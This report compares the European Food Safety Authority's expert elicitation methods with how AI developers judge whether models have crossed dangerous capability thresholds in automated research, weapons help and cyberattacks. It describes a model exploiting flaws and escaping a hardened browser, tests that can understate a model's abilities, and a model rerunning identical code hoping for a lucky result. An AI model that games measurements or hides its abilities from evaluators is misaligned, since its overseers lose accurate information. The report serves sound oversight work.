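# What food and chemical safety agencies' expert elicitation practice offers AI capability thresholds

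## Expert judgement in food safety and in AI safety decisions

Expert knowledge elicitation (EKE) is a systematic, documented and reviewable process for obtaining experts' judgements of uncertain quantities, usually as probability distributions. Food and chemical safety agencies use it when a decision needs a number that no study supplies, such as the dose at which a newly discovered bacterium makes people ill. Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar problem. Before releasing a model, they have to judge whether its dangerous abilities have reached a level that calls for stronger safeguards, and their tests increasingly fail to answer this. So they ask people, mostly their own staff, and follow much less written procedure than the agencies do.

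The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food and animal feed, has the fullest expert elicitation procedure among food and chemical agencies.

### Why EFSA's scientists do not decide

The EU founded EFSA in 2002 after a decade of food scares. The most serious was bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably passed to people, as a fatal brain disease. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 1997 that the European Commission had put managing the beef market ahead of human health. In 1999, dioxins contaminated Belgian animal feed, and then eggs and poultry.

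Legislators responded by dividing the work. Under Regulation 178/2002, the law that created EFSA, the authority's scientists are the risk assessors, who estimate how likely a harm is and how severe. The risk managers, chiefly the Commission and the member states, decide whether to ban, limit or allow a product. EFSA cannot withdraw a product from sale. The roles are separate because someone who will have to defend a decision has a motive to skew the estimate behind it. When a separate body publishes the estimate, anyone can also see whether the managers departed from it.

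EFSA applies the same division to uncertainty. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) makes assessors responsible for describing how uncertain an answer is, and decision-makers responsible for deciding what that uncertainty should mean for the decision. This division is also one reason the paper gives for preferring numbers to words. A phrase like "low risk" is ambiguous, and it tends to imply a judgement about whether the risk is low enough, which is for decision-makers to make.

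Other agencies divide risk assessment and decision-making differently. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both assesses the risks of pesticides, industrial chemicals and pollutants and decides how to regulate them. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gives opinions on restricting hazardous substances, and the European Commission makes the decision. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme publishes assessment methods for national agencies to use but does not regulate.

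### How EFSA put expert judgement on paper

EFSA's panels relied on expert judgement from the start, as any risk assessor must. Over about a dozen years, EFSA required them to show more of that judgement. In 2006 its Scientific Committee recommended, but did not require, that panels handle uncertainty about dietary exposure in tiers, starting with a description in words and moving, where needed, to calculations with fixed values and then to probabilities.

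In 2012 EFSA set up a working group on expert judgement, which produced the 278-page *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). EFSA argued that evidence is often absent, conflicting or of doubtful relevance, so assessors end up asking experts whether or not they have a method for doing so. Psychological research had also shown that unaided experts are often biased, particularly in judging their own uncertainty.

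The manual distinguishes between asking experts for a known fact and asking them to estimate an unknown quantity. Experts can give different estimates without any of them being at fault, whereas those who know a fact will all give the same answer. The organisers therefore need people who can estimate the quantity and say realistically how far off they might be. Each expert must give more than a best guess, for instance the values that the quantity has a 95%, a 50% and a 5% chance of exceeding, and a trained elicitor builds a probability distribution from the answers.

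EFSA divides expert elicitation into four phases, from defining the problem to writing up the results, and assigns each to a named group that must deliver a document at the end. It offers three methods for questioning experts (Sheffield, Cooke and Delphi), which differ mainly in how they combine several experts' answers into one. The working group also recommended training for EFSA's staff and for those who would steer an elicitation, because they need practice as well as a manual.

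Panels may choose whether to use the manual, but EFSA's 2018 guidance made uncertainty analysis mandatory for all of its scientific assessments. Benford and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the guidance. Every EFSA panel and unit first tried a draft on at least one assessment during a one-year trial. Some objections concerned putting numbers on uncertainty at all, largely because the numbers would rest on expert judgement. Others held that certain kinds of assessment did not need uncertainty analysis. The Scientific Committee granted no exemptions, but it addressed the worry about time by letting the effort vary from a few days for an urgent request to months or years for a complex one. Formal expert knowledge elicitation (EKE) is one of many methods in the guidance, and a panel short of time may use an informal version.

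One of those objections, which an AI company could also raise, is that some food laws require an unqualified yes or no, and a probability is neither. The Committee replied that assessors and managers can agree on criteria for converting a probability into a yes or no. If a panel knows that managers require 95% certainty to call something safe, it can calculate the probability and then give an unqualified answer.

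### Capability thresholds and who judges them

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on severe risks from its models. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are required. The threshold judgement is the decision about whether a model has crossed one. The public usually learns of this decision from the system card, the report on tests and safeguards released with the model.

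AI developers also use the word "elicitation", but for something unrelated to expert knowledge elicitation (EKE), which deals with the people who interpret the results. Capability elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance in testing, because a careless test can make a model look weaker than it is. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its first year under its own framework, it admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step before answering.

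Anthropic's framework is the most detailed on who decides. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, and one automated research and development (R&D). The R&D threshold is the hardest to judge. Anthropic will count it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles from its former rate, to two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by about 81.

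Under the policy, Anthropic's internal specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then jointly make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic will do about it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. For updates tied to a single model, the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a shorter process in which the officer decides alone.

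Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees both. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, internal governance bodies decide whether the safety argument is adequate for a model that has reached one of the company's thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels.

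None of the three companies separates risk assessment from risk management, as the EU does between EFSA and the Commission. Each company assesses the risk, manages it and sells the product. Anthropic more or less concedes the point in its policy, where it argues that third parties should probably determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

Some threshold judgements cause little trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, announced that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI does not name who made this judgement, but a positive finding depends less on who makes it, because a working exploit demonstrates the ability.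 Nearly all the difficult judgements are that a model has not yet reached a threshold, since a failed attempt may only show that the testers prompted the model badly.

### From ruling out to weighing up

Anthropic, at least, used to have a simpler procedure for deciding that a model had not yet reached a capability threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy tied each capability level to a set of required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not have them ready in time. In its system cards, Anthropic accordingly considered whether each test could "rule out" a threshold or "rule it in". A model that failed a test lacked some ability it would need in order to be dangerous, so the failure was enough to rule out the threshold.

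Anthropic (2026) replaced this scheme in February with version 3.0. The company must still address whether a model has crossed the thresholds, but its cards now put less weight on ruling this in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Where it believes its safeguards already suffice, it may go into less detail on whether the model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable, because a developer with the safeguards in place loses little by being unsure about the threshold. But it also means the company publishes less of its reasoning on the question an outsider would want to check.

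The thresholds have also changed. In April Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to people trying to develop novel weapons, because they made those people more productive. The company judged the model against the meaning it had intended, and in May it rewrote the threshold to match, so that the model must now be able to substitute for scarce world-class specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to this threshold and to the one for automated R&D. Rewording a bad question is better than keeping it, but anyone comparing judgements from different months has to check which wording was used for each.

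### When models pass every test

Anthropic gave up on ruling out that its models had reached its AI R&D threshold, partly because its tests could no longer do so. On February 10, 2026, the company reported of Claude Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners for cyber defence, has the details.

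Earlier cards had used a set of automated research tasks to rule out the threshold, but Mythos Preview did too well on them for that. It made one piece of code run 399 times faster, and Anthropic considers a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of human work. It sped up the training of a language model 52-fold, against a mark of 4-fold. It missed the 40-hour mark on a compiler-writing task, where it passed 77% of the complex tests and needed 90%. A test of this design is informative only when the model fails, and Anthropic set the results aside when it made its determination.

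The remaining evidence was less conclusive. Anthropic combined scores from hundreds of benchmarks into one index and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend, so the range extends both below and above the doubling set in the policy. This ratio is not quite the quantity in the policy, which also requires that automation be a plausible cause, and Anthropic concluded that the gains came from other factors. That conclusion may well be right, but it depended on someone's judgement about the causes because the measurement did not settle the question.

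Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level with three more months of work on the software around it. After a similar survey on Opus 4.6, the figures had dropped when Anthropic discussed the answers with respondents. The company suspected the same would happen with this survey, but it did not hold those discussions.

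The judgement rested less on the index or the survey than on the experience of Anthropic's staff, who had used Mythos Preview heavily in their daily work. It did not seem close to substituting for them, especially the senior ones. The company calls this a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on dealings with employees and observation of how research was going. It considers the decision informed but adds that "it is inherently difficult to make its basis legible". It reasonably explains that the model excels at any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test, so the remaining weaknesses are those that nobody has managed to write down as a test.

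Anthropic gave three examples of failures to convey the intuition. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model was writing, and found more after asking it to check its facts. In another, the model gave two confident and contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own programming interface behaves, when a single trial call would have settled the question. In the third, it ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation job, many of them reruns of identical code in the hope of getting a better time by luck. A reader cannot infer "not close" from these three examples, although they do look unlike the work of a good engineer. Anthropic picked them for being representative and easy to share, rather than by sampling, and the reader doesn't know how often such failures happen or how often human colleagues commit their own.

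Anthropic took a different approach in the biology part of the same card. More than a dozen specialists rated how much help Mythos Preview would give to someone planning a biological attack, on a scale from 0 to 4 with a written description of each grade. Under the rule Anthropic published for reading the scores, a median of 2 or more would be a meaningful signal that the model could help with known weapons. For novel weapons, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give it a 4. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. This falls short of EKE because no expert stated a probability or a range, but outsiders can see how Anthropic got from the scores to its conclusion and can dispute the rule.

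The same difficulty arose with later models. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 "well below" them, and judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not yet stand in for rare weapons expertise. That phrase could mean a 5% chance of being wrong or a 40% chance. EFSA's Scientific Committee asked its panels for numbers to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

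Outside evaluators have had the same problem. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and METR (2026) reported that it could not use them to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 three months later, its main evidence was information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also used background on earlier models and a few tests of its own. The questionnaire and interview were a kind of expert elicitation, but without the procedure that food safety agencies use. In November, METR (2026) was "uncertain" whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D, but thought it unlikely.

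Anthropic again found that the model had not crossed the threshold, but this time the finding was openly disputed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the company's judgement on biological weapons but rejects the one on automated R&D. He cites a separate METR estimate, made days earlier, that AI was speeding up R&D inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. It is debatable whether that factor measures what the policy means by a doubled rate of progress, and Anthropic has long insisted that faster researchers do not mean equally faster progress. If it does, a threshold of 2 lies inside the range, and the useful question is how likely the true figure is to exceed 2. Mowshowitz also complains more broadly that these assessments remain "a function of vibes", in that the company gathers a great deal of data and then somebody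 decides.

EFSA's panels also decide by judgement, and EFSA has them record how they reached it rather than trying to remove judgement from the decision. In this report, a judgement is auditable when the people who made it have recorded it so that an outsider can see the question, the experts, the evidence and the reasons, and could in principle repeat the exercise. An auditable judgement can still be wrong, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's view of Mythos Preview may have been sound. Readers of the system card know the question, the office that answered it and some of the evidence, but not which employees the officer talked to, what those employees were asked or how far they disagreed. Nobody outside the company could repeat those conversations.

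## Setting the question, the experts and the roles

At EFSA, much of the work that makes a judgement repeatable comes before anyone questions an expert. The scientists have to show that they need experts, write a question that has one true answer, and decide what kinds of experts they want before discussing names.

### Deciding whether to ask experts

EFSA's scientists first try to avoid the need for an elicitation. For each assessment, a Working Group writes down a model of the risk, searches publications and databases for every quantity in it, and summarises the findings in a background report. EFSA also advises the group to consult a few specialists at this stage, who may know of data the search missed.

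The group doesn't need to elicit a quantity if the search finds its value or an estimate with a known margin of error. It may also borrow a figure for something very similar, such as the incubation period of a related animal infection, and widen the margin slightly. Suppose the borrowed figure has a standard deviation of 3 days, and the group thinks the two infections might differ by about 1 day. The new standard deviation is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 days. EFSA allows such borrowing only when the uncertainty it adds is much smaller than the other uncertainties in the model.

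AI developers borrow in a similar way. When OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the "High" threshold, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ordinarily requires no extra safeguards for the new model unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. This is sensible, but the framework doesn't include an estimate of how far the new model might differ from the old one, which would be the equivalent of the 1 day.

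Most quantities fit none of these cases. For them, the Working Group makes what EFSA calls a minimal assessment. It agrees on a best estimate, m, and a margin of error, s, so that the true value is at least twice as likely to lie between m − s and m + s as outside that range. On a bell curve with standard deviation s, the odds are about two to one. EFSA adds "at least" because people tend to understate their uncertainty. The procedure is crude but good enough to show which quantities deserve more work.

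The group finds these with a sensitivity analysis. It runs the model with one quantity at m − s and again at m + s, keeps everything else at its best estimate, and notes how much the result changes. Suppose the result is the weight of infected meat entering the food chain, which is the number of infected animals times the infected meat per animal. The group's estimates (invented here) are 200 ± 150 animals and 30 ± 5 kg per animal. Increasing the number of animals from 50 to 350 raises the result by 9,000 kg, from 1,500 kg to 10,500 kg. Increasing the meat per animal from 25 kg to 35 kg raises it by 2,000 kg, from 5,000 kg to 7,000 kg. The group should therefore ask experts about the number of animals.

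A group relying on intuition could easily have chosen the other quantity, because an extra kilogram per animal adds 200 kg to the total, while an extra animal adds only 30 kg. EFSA rejects informal choices because a quantity's importance depends on both how strongly it affects the result and how uncertain it is, and people find it hard to weigh the two in their heads.

The same calculation would help with Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D, which requires that the rate of progress has doubled and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic measured recent improvement at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the former rate, or roughly 3, give or take 1.2. If its staff attributed 30% of the extra progress to automation, give or take 25 percentage points (invented figures), the speed-up due to automation would be 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.6. Varying the measured rate gives results from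 1.24 to 1.96, while varying the share gives results from 1.1 to 2.1. Because the share matters more, if Anthropic has time for only one careful elicitation, it should ask why progress sped up rather than ask about the trend line. For Mythos Preview, it settled the question of cause by unrecorded judgement.

EFSA does not allow a Working Group to use minimal assessment for every quantity. If the group puts none of the important quantities through a full elicitation, it must warn readers that its conclusions may not hold up.

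### Cheaper ways to ask

Full elicitation takes too many resources for most questions, so EFSA's panels have less formal options. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, describe a "semi-formal" version, which is more streamlined but still needs a trained person to lead it. Three options are less formal still: minimal assessment, a judgement by the Working Group as a whole, and a judgement by one expert. Even the simplest requires a well-defined question, a review of the evidence and a record of the experts' reasons. *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments* reserves the formal and semi-formal versions mainly for questions that no study answers directly, such as the value of a quantity, the ranking of several risks or the certainty of a statement.

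A light exercise can involve very few people. For *Microbiological safety of aged meat*, a 2023 EFSA opinion, the five members of the Working Group served as the experts. Each privately indicated how certain they were that five statements were correct, using EFSA's standard probability ranges (such as 66–90% for "likely") or a range of their own. They then met to discuss the answers and reached a consensus. An AI company could do the same for its next threshold judgement without hiring anyone, and readers would at least learn how confident the judges were.

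Assessors can save even more effort by using the ready-made distributions that the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme provides for gaps that keep recurring. For example, toxicologists often have to allow for people being more sensitive to a chemical than the animals in a study, even after a correction for body size. The WHO default for the remaining ratio of human to animal sensitivity has a central value of 1 and a 5% chance of exceeding 3. Assessors can use it without convening a panel because it draws on experience with many earlier chemicals.

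AI developers also face a recurring gap, between the capability they measure and what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of capability elicitation as a lower bound because outsiders may later find better prompts and tools, but its framework gives no typical size for the gap. A developer could estimate one by re-testing its old models every few months and apply it to new models, although the estimate would go out of date much faster than a comparable figure for rats.

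OpenAI does have tiers of effort. Every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The company's Safety Advisory Group can then order a "deep dive", which may include consulting experts or commissioning laboratory studies. But the framework leaves that choice to the group and has no counterpart to the sensitivity analysis, so an outsider cannot tell why one model got a deep dive and another did not.

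### A question with one true answer

When a Working Group consults experts, Benford and colleagues require a question that a study could settle in principle. The study can be hypothetical and impossibly large, but everyone involved must agree that its result would give the answer for certain. A question about the average body weight of the EU population at a given moment qualifies, although nobody could weigh everyone at once. When nobody can directly observe a property, such as a chemical's tendency to damage genes, an official procedure for establishing it can serve as its definition.

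The scientists and the decision-makers must agree on the definition of an assessment's main question. If the scientists cannot define the question well, Benford and colleagues doubt that any scientific assessment of it is appropriate, with or without probabilities.

Benford and colleagues have drafters go through the question word by word and define or replace terms such as "high", "negligible" and "safe", using numbers where possible.

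EFSA's manual uses an invented case to show how to write a question. Border inspectors have found a new bacterium in a food from outside the EU, and EFSA wants to know the lowest level of contamination that inspectors need to be able to detect. This depends on how much the bacteria multiply or die off before the food reaches the consumer. In the model, the level at the consumer is the level at the border times a factor, R. Nobody has measured R, and the routes from border to consumer vary too much for a more detailed model.

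Food inspectors and companies' quality staff know these journeys best, but they are used to thinking in levels of contamination and would struggle to estimate a growth factor. Under the manual's method, they therefore imagine a consignment that crosses the border with 100 colony-forming units (roughly, living bacteria) per gram and then travels under usual conditions. They estimate the level when it reaches the end user, and the analysts divide by 100 to get R. An estimate of 500 gives an R of 5, and an estimate of 20 gives an R of 0.2. As EFSA points out, the method assumes that R does not depend on the starting level.

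The group in the example considers and rejects three other wordings. The first is about how many hours the food spends above 28 °C, the temperature at which the bacterium starts to grow significantly. The second is about the percentage of consignments that spend at least six hours above 28 °C. The third is about the level that only 5% of consignments would exceed. EFSA concedes that answers to the third wording, if experts gave them for several percentages, would be more useful to the risk assessment, but considers this question harder for the experts.

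The chosen wording fails a test EFSA adopted four years later, that perfect information would give a single answer. A consignment left on a hot quay will arrive with more bacteria than one in a refrigerated lorry, so the answer differs between consignments. The 2018 principles therefore tell assessors to ask about a fixed feature of the whole set of consignments, such as the average or the level that 5% exceed, which is the wording the manual had rejected. The manual does tell organisers to explain that an expert's range must cover both the variation between journeys and the expert's own ignorance, but two experts with the same beliefs could still combine these differently.

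An AI model's performance varies in the same way. The model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, or help one user far more than another. A question about whether "the model" can help "a novice" therefore has the same defect as a question about "a consignment".

### OpenAI's thresholds as questions

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novices could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It does not define "meaningful", and the threshold includes neither a time limit nor the proportion of novices who must succeed.

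One way to make this a question that EFSA would accept is to describe an imaginary experiment:

| Element | OpenAI's threshold | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with a basic relevant technical background | Adults with a science degree and no professional laboratory experience |
| Task | Creating known threats | A fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks that specialists have chosen as a stand-in |
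| Time | Not stated | Twelve weeks |
| Comparison group | Tools available in 2021 | Similar people with the tools of 2021 and no AI model |
| Outcome | "Meaningful" assistance | Difference in the percentage of people who complete every task |

The organisers randomly assign a very large number of such people to work either with the model, its safeguards turned off, or without it. By how many percentage points is the completion rate higher with the model than without it? This question has one true answer, and an expert who does not know it can still give a range.

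The rewriting also takes a decision away from the experts. Whether a rise of 10 points is "meaningful" depends on how much risk society should bear, which biologists can't settle scientifically. OpenAI's leadership would have to choose the number in advance. If the panel then put the chance of exceeding 10 points at 30%, the leadership would also have to say whether 30% was too high. At present the word "meaningful" covers both decisions, and neither is made public.

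The harmless tasks measure laboratory skill, however, and a real attacker would have to do a good deal outside the laboratory. Experts would also need to judge how well the harmless tasks represent the real danger. EFSA's test would permit a question about the real task, since the experiment can be imaginary. But the experts' reasons would then contain details that nobody should publish, and no one could ever check the answer. With harmless tasks, researchers could run a smaller version of the experiment and see whether the experts had been roughly right.

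An average can also hide a model's effect on the people who matter most. A model that made no difference to 999 novices but enabled one exceptionally determined person to succeed would raise the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The question also excludes groups, and individuals who keep trying for years. A second question about the most capable 1% of participants would help somewhat.

Vague wording also has an advantage, because a company can apply "meaningful assistance" to a kind of help that nobody foresaw when it wrote the policy. The twelve-week experiment covers only what its designers thought of. This is a good reason to keep the threshold broad in the policy, but not to use the same broad wording when asking people to judge whether it has been met. They can answer several narrow questions instead, and the company can publish how the answers bear on the threshold.

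The Critical threshold in cybersecurity poses a different problem because a model can reach it in two ways. One is to find unknown flaws and build working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The other is to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. EFSA advises against asking about two things at once, so experts should judge each condition separately. Suppose they give the first a 20% probability and the second 10%. The chance that at least one holds is then between 20% and 30%, depending on how much the two overlap, and is 28% if they are independent.

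OpenAI had much stronger evidence about GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a test of building exploits for known flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of the computer, and it gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system.

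These results show beyond doubt that Astra can attack such targets, but OpenAI describes only two, and the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. Extending the finding to many systems is a judgement, though a reasonable one, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software and a large number of other systems depend on them. With a less capable model, the answer might depend on whether "many" meant three systems or thirty.

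### Acting before the answer is known

OpenAI often avoids the question of whether a model has reached its High capability threshold by assuming that it has. In June 2025, the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High in biology, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent that rating the next month. By December, the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" all three models in that family as High in both areas.

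OpenAI did much the same at the Critical level. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, the day after staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical for Astra. The company tightened security, extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. On September 1, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

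This is a good way to run a company under uncertainty. Wrongly treating a model as dangerous costs some money and annoys some users, but wrongly treating it as safe could be far worse. A food agency that assumes the worst about a pesticide reasons the same way. But Benford and colleagues point out that a cautious assumption contains two judgements, one about how likely it is to hold and one about whether that likelihood is acceptable. "Cannot rule out" combines them, and because the company did not publish its estimates, nobody can later check whether they were accurate.

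Caution also becomes more burdensome at higher capability levels. For the Critical level in biology, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company will not want to halt development merely because a model might have reached that level, so it will need to determine whether the model has.

### Three groups with separate jobs

EFSA divides an elicitation among three groups so that nobody both frames the question and judges the answer. The Working Group decides that it needs experts and justifies this in its report. A Steering Group then settles the wording of the question, the expert panel and the method. In the case of the new bacterium, the Steering Group consists of one specialist on the pathogen, one EFSA employee trained in elicitation, two administrators and, once appointed, the elicitor. The elicitor leads the Elicitation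 Group, which handles all direct contact with the experts and should have no position on the subject. For contentious questions, EFSA strongly recommends using a neutral outside elicitor.

Each stage ends with a review. The panel chair and the head of the responsible EFSA unit must approve the Working Group's case before the Steering Group starts, and EFSA checks the Steering Group's plan before anyone questions the experts. The Working Group can then evaluate the results with some detachment, since it did not run the exercise.

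These roles can overlap. The Steering Group may be a subset of the Working Group, and in a light exercise such as the one on aged meat, the same five people wrote the assessment and served as the experts. EFSA relies on its panels to catch mistakes, because a panel has to review and adopt what its Working Group produces.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group combines several of these jobs. It approves the accounts of possible harm that the thresholds are based on, receives the test results, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. Dividing these jobs wouldn't require many people. One employee could write the question before the test results arrived, and an outsider could collect the members' answers privately before the group met.

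### Choosing experts by profile

EFSA's Steering Group describes the experts it needs before it considers any names. It draws up a grid of kinds of knowledge against countries and occupations, and marks which knowledge is essential. For the new bacterium, essential knowledge covers transport, production and trade, and conditions at the end user. Skill with probabilities is only desirable, because the organisers can teach it. The group settles on six people: an importer, a microbiologist, a food scientist, a border inspector and two quality inspectors from different processing sites. Each needs at least five years' relevant experience, and the two scientists also need a relevant academic education and a record of research.

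The group fills the grid by searching databases and publications and asking the people it finds to suggest others. People tend to suggest friends who agree with them and may share their interests, so EFSA advises asking candidates to name people they disagree with.

Candidates also fill in a questionnaire, which covers how often and how soon they find out whether their judgements at work were right. EFSA cites Bolger and Wright, who reviewed 20 studies of expert judgement and concluded that in half of them there was no reason to expect good judgement, because the experts could not have learned the task or the outcome was too unpredictable. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but life insurance underwriters may wait years for a claim, and their biases were similar to those of untrained students. People who judge AI capability thresholds are closer to the underwriters,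 because they may never find out if they wrongly conclude that a model cannot help novices.

A panel of fewer than five experts will rarely be diverse enough. Aspinall, who has run more than 20 panels, found that adding experts beyond 8 to 15 changed little, and EFSA recommends about six to ten for a workshop. The panel for the new bacterium only just reaches the minimum, because the importer may lack experience with bacterial measurements and might therefore join the discussion without giving numerical estimates.

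Adding experts helps only if they think differently from the rest of the group. Otherwise the group becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview, which is more than enough people by these standards, but they all worked for the same company, on the same kind of research, with much the same information.

### Interests on both sides

EFSA's elicitation manual has surprisingly little on conflicts of interest. Organisers can ask experts about them when inviting them, and should aim for as wide a range of vested interests as possible so that no single interest dominates. EFSA's general independence policy has stricter rules, under which panel and Working Group members declare their interests and the agency decides whether to exclude a member.

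Critics have long considered these rules too weak. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined four EU agencies and concluded that none managed conflicts of interest adequately, although it considered EFSA's policy one of the more advanced. In 2017 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 46% of EFSA's panel experts had financial conflicts of interest, by its own definition. EFSA adopted a new policy that year, with a two-year waiting period after certain kinds of work for industry. The campaigners objected that the policy considered only interests within the remit of the expert's own panel, so a scientist could take a company's money for one subject and advise EFSA on another. However, a ban on everyone with industry funding would exclude many of the most knowledgeable experts. Critics can dispute EFSA's choice of experts only because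 it publishes their names and interests.

EFSA's critics worry that some of its experts have ties to companies whose products they assess. An AI developer is in a much more awkward position, because nearly everyone who makes a threshold judgement works for the company that makes the product, and many own shares in it. OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as made up of the company's own leaders. The group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion, and the company uses outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available.

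A developer can reply that only insiders know the model well enough, and EFSA's manual partly supports this. According to the manual, the best available experts will in many cases include people from industry with practical experience. Aspinall found that engineers did better than academics on a panel about dam failures, perhaps because of their practical experience. Anthropic's staff had worked with Mythos Preview every day before anyone outside had seen it, and METR's later assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on what Anthropic told it.

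The strength of the argument depends on the threshold. For automated R&D, the subject is research inside the company, so outsiders start at a disadvantage. For biological weapons, the main uncertainty is what people with little training can do in a laboratory, and an AI company's staff have no special knowledge of that. Anthropic evidently agrees, since it had more than a dozen specialists rate Mythos Preview's help with biological attacks.

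Even on automated R&D, the people who know the model best should make up only part of the panel. EFSA's procedure would put a few heavy users of the model together with researchers from other organisations, professionals who measure AI progress and at least one person who had publicly disagreed with the company's last judgement. The outsiders would need confidentiality agreements and several weeks with the model. A neutral elicitor would collect everyone's estimates, and if the insiders' were much lower than the rest, the company would have to explain why.

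## Asking for probabilities in ways that reduce bias

Experts rarely have a probability in mind before someone asks for one. They work it out on the spot, so the wording and order of the questions affect the answer. EFSA's manual therefore gives the elicitor a fixed sequence of questions, and most of the steps counter a known bias.

The probabilities experts give are degrees of belief. The number of bacteria needed to make a person ill has one true value, so nobody can count how often it exceeds 1,000. An expert who gives a 40% probability that it exceeds 1,000 is describing how sure they are.

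### Four biases

Anchoring means staying too close to the first number one hears or thinks of. If an elicitor asks whether more than 10% of a herd is infected, an expert who was sure the figure was under 5% may start to treat 10% as plausible. An AI company creates the same problem when it asks its staff whether progress has doubled, with a factor of 2 as the anchor.

Availability bias means giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. An inspector who rejected a spoiled consignment last week will probably overestimate how often consignments spoil.

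In expert elicitation, overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow. An engineer who is 90% sure she will meet each deadline but misses half of them is overconfident.

Group pressure makes people go along with views they don't share. A junior toxicologist who privately thinks the risk is 30% may say 10% because the head of department just did. EFSA also warns that discussion can make a whole group more certain than the information they exchanged justifies.

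### Training the experts

EFSA allows one to two hours for training. The elicitor starts by drawing a probability curve for something fixed, such as the distance between two cities, and explains that the more likely values lie under the higher parts of the curve. Scientists often need this explanation because many learned that probability applies only to events that repeat.

Other experts object that they know too little to answer. EFSA responds with an example about the European Central Bank's interest rate one year ahead. One curve puts practically all the probability between 1.25% and 1.75%, and another spreads it evenly from 0% to 10,000%. Nobody accepts either curve, which shows that even a very uncertain person has some knowledge to express.

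The elicitor also asks the experts not to exaggerate for safety's sake. If an expert raises an estimate to be careful and the risk assessors then add their own safety margin, nobody can tell how cautious the result is. An AI company's employees might bias their answers towards caution or towards releasing the model, and either would hide their real opinion from the decision-maker.

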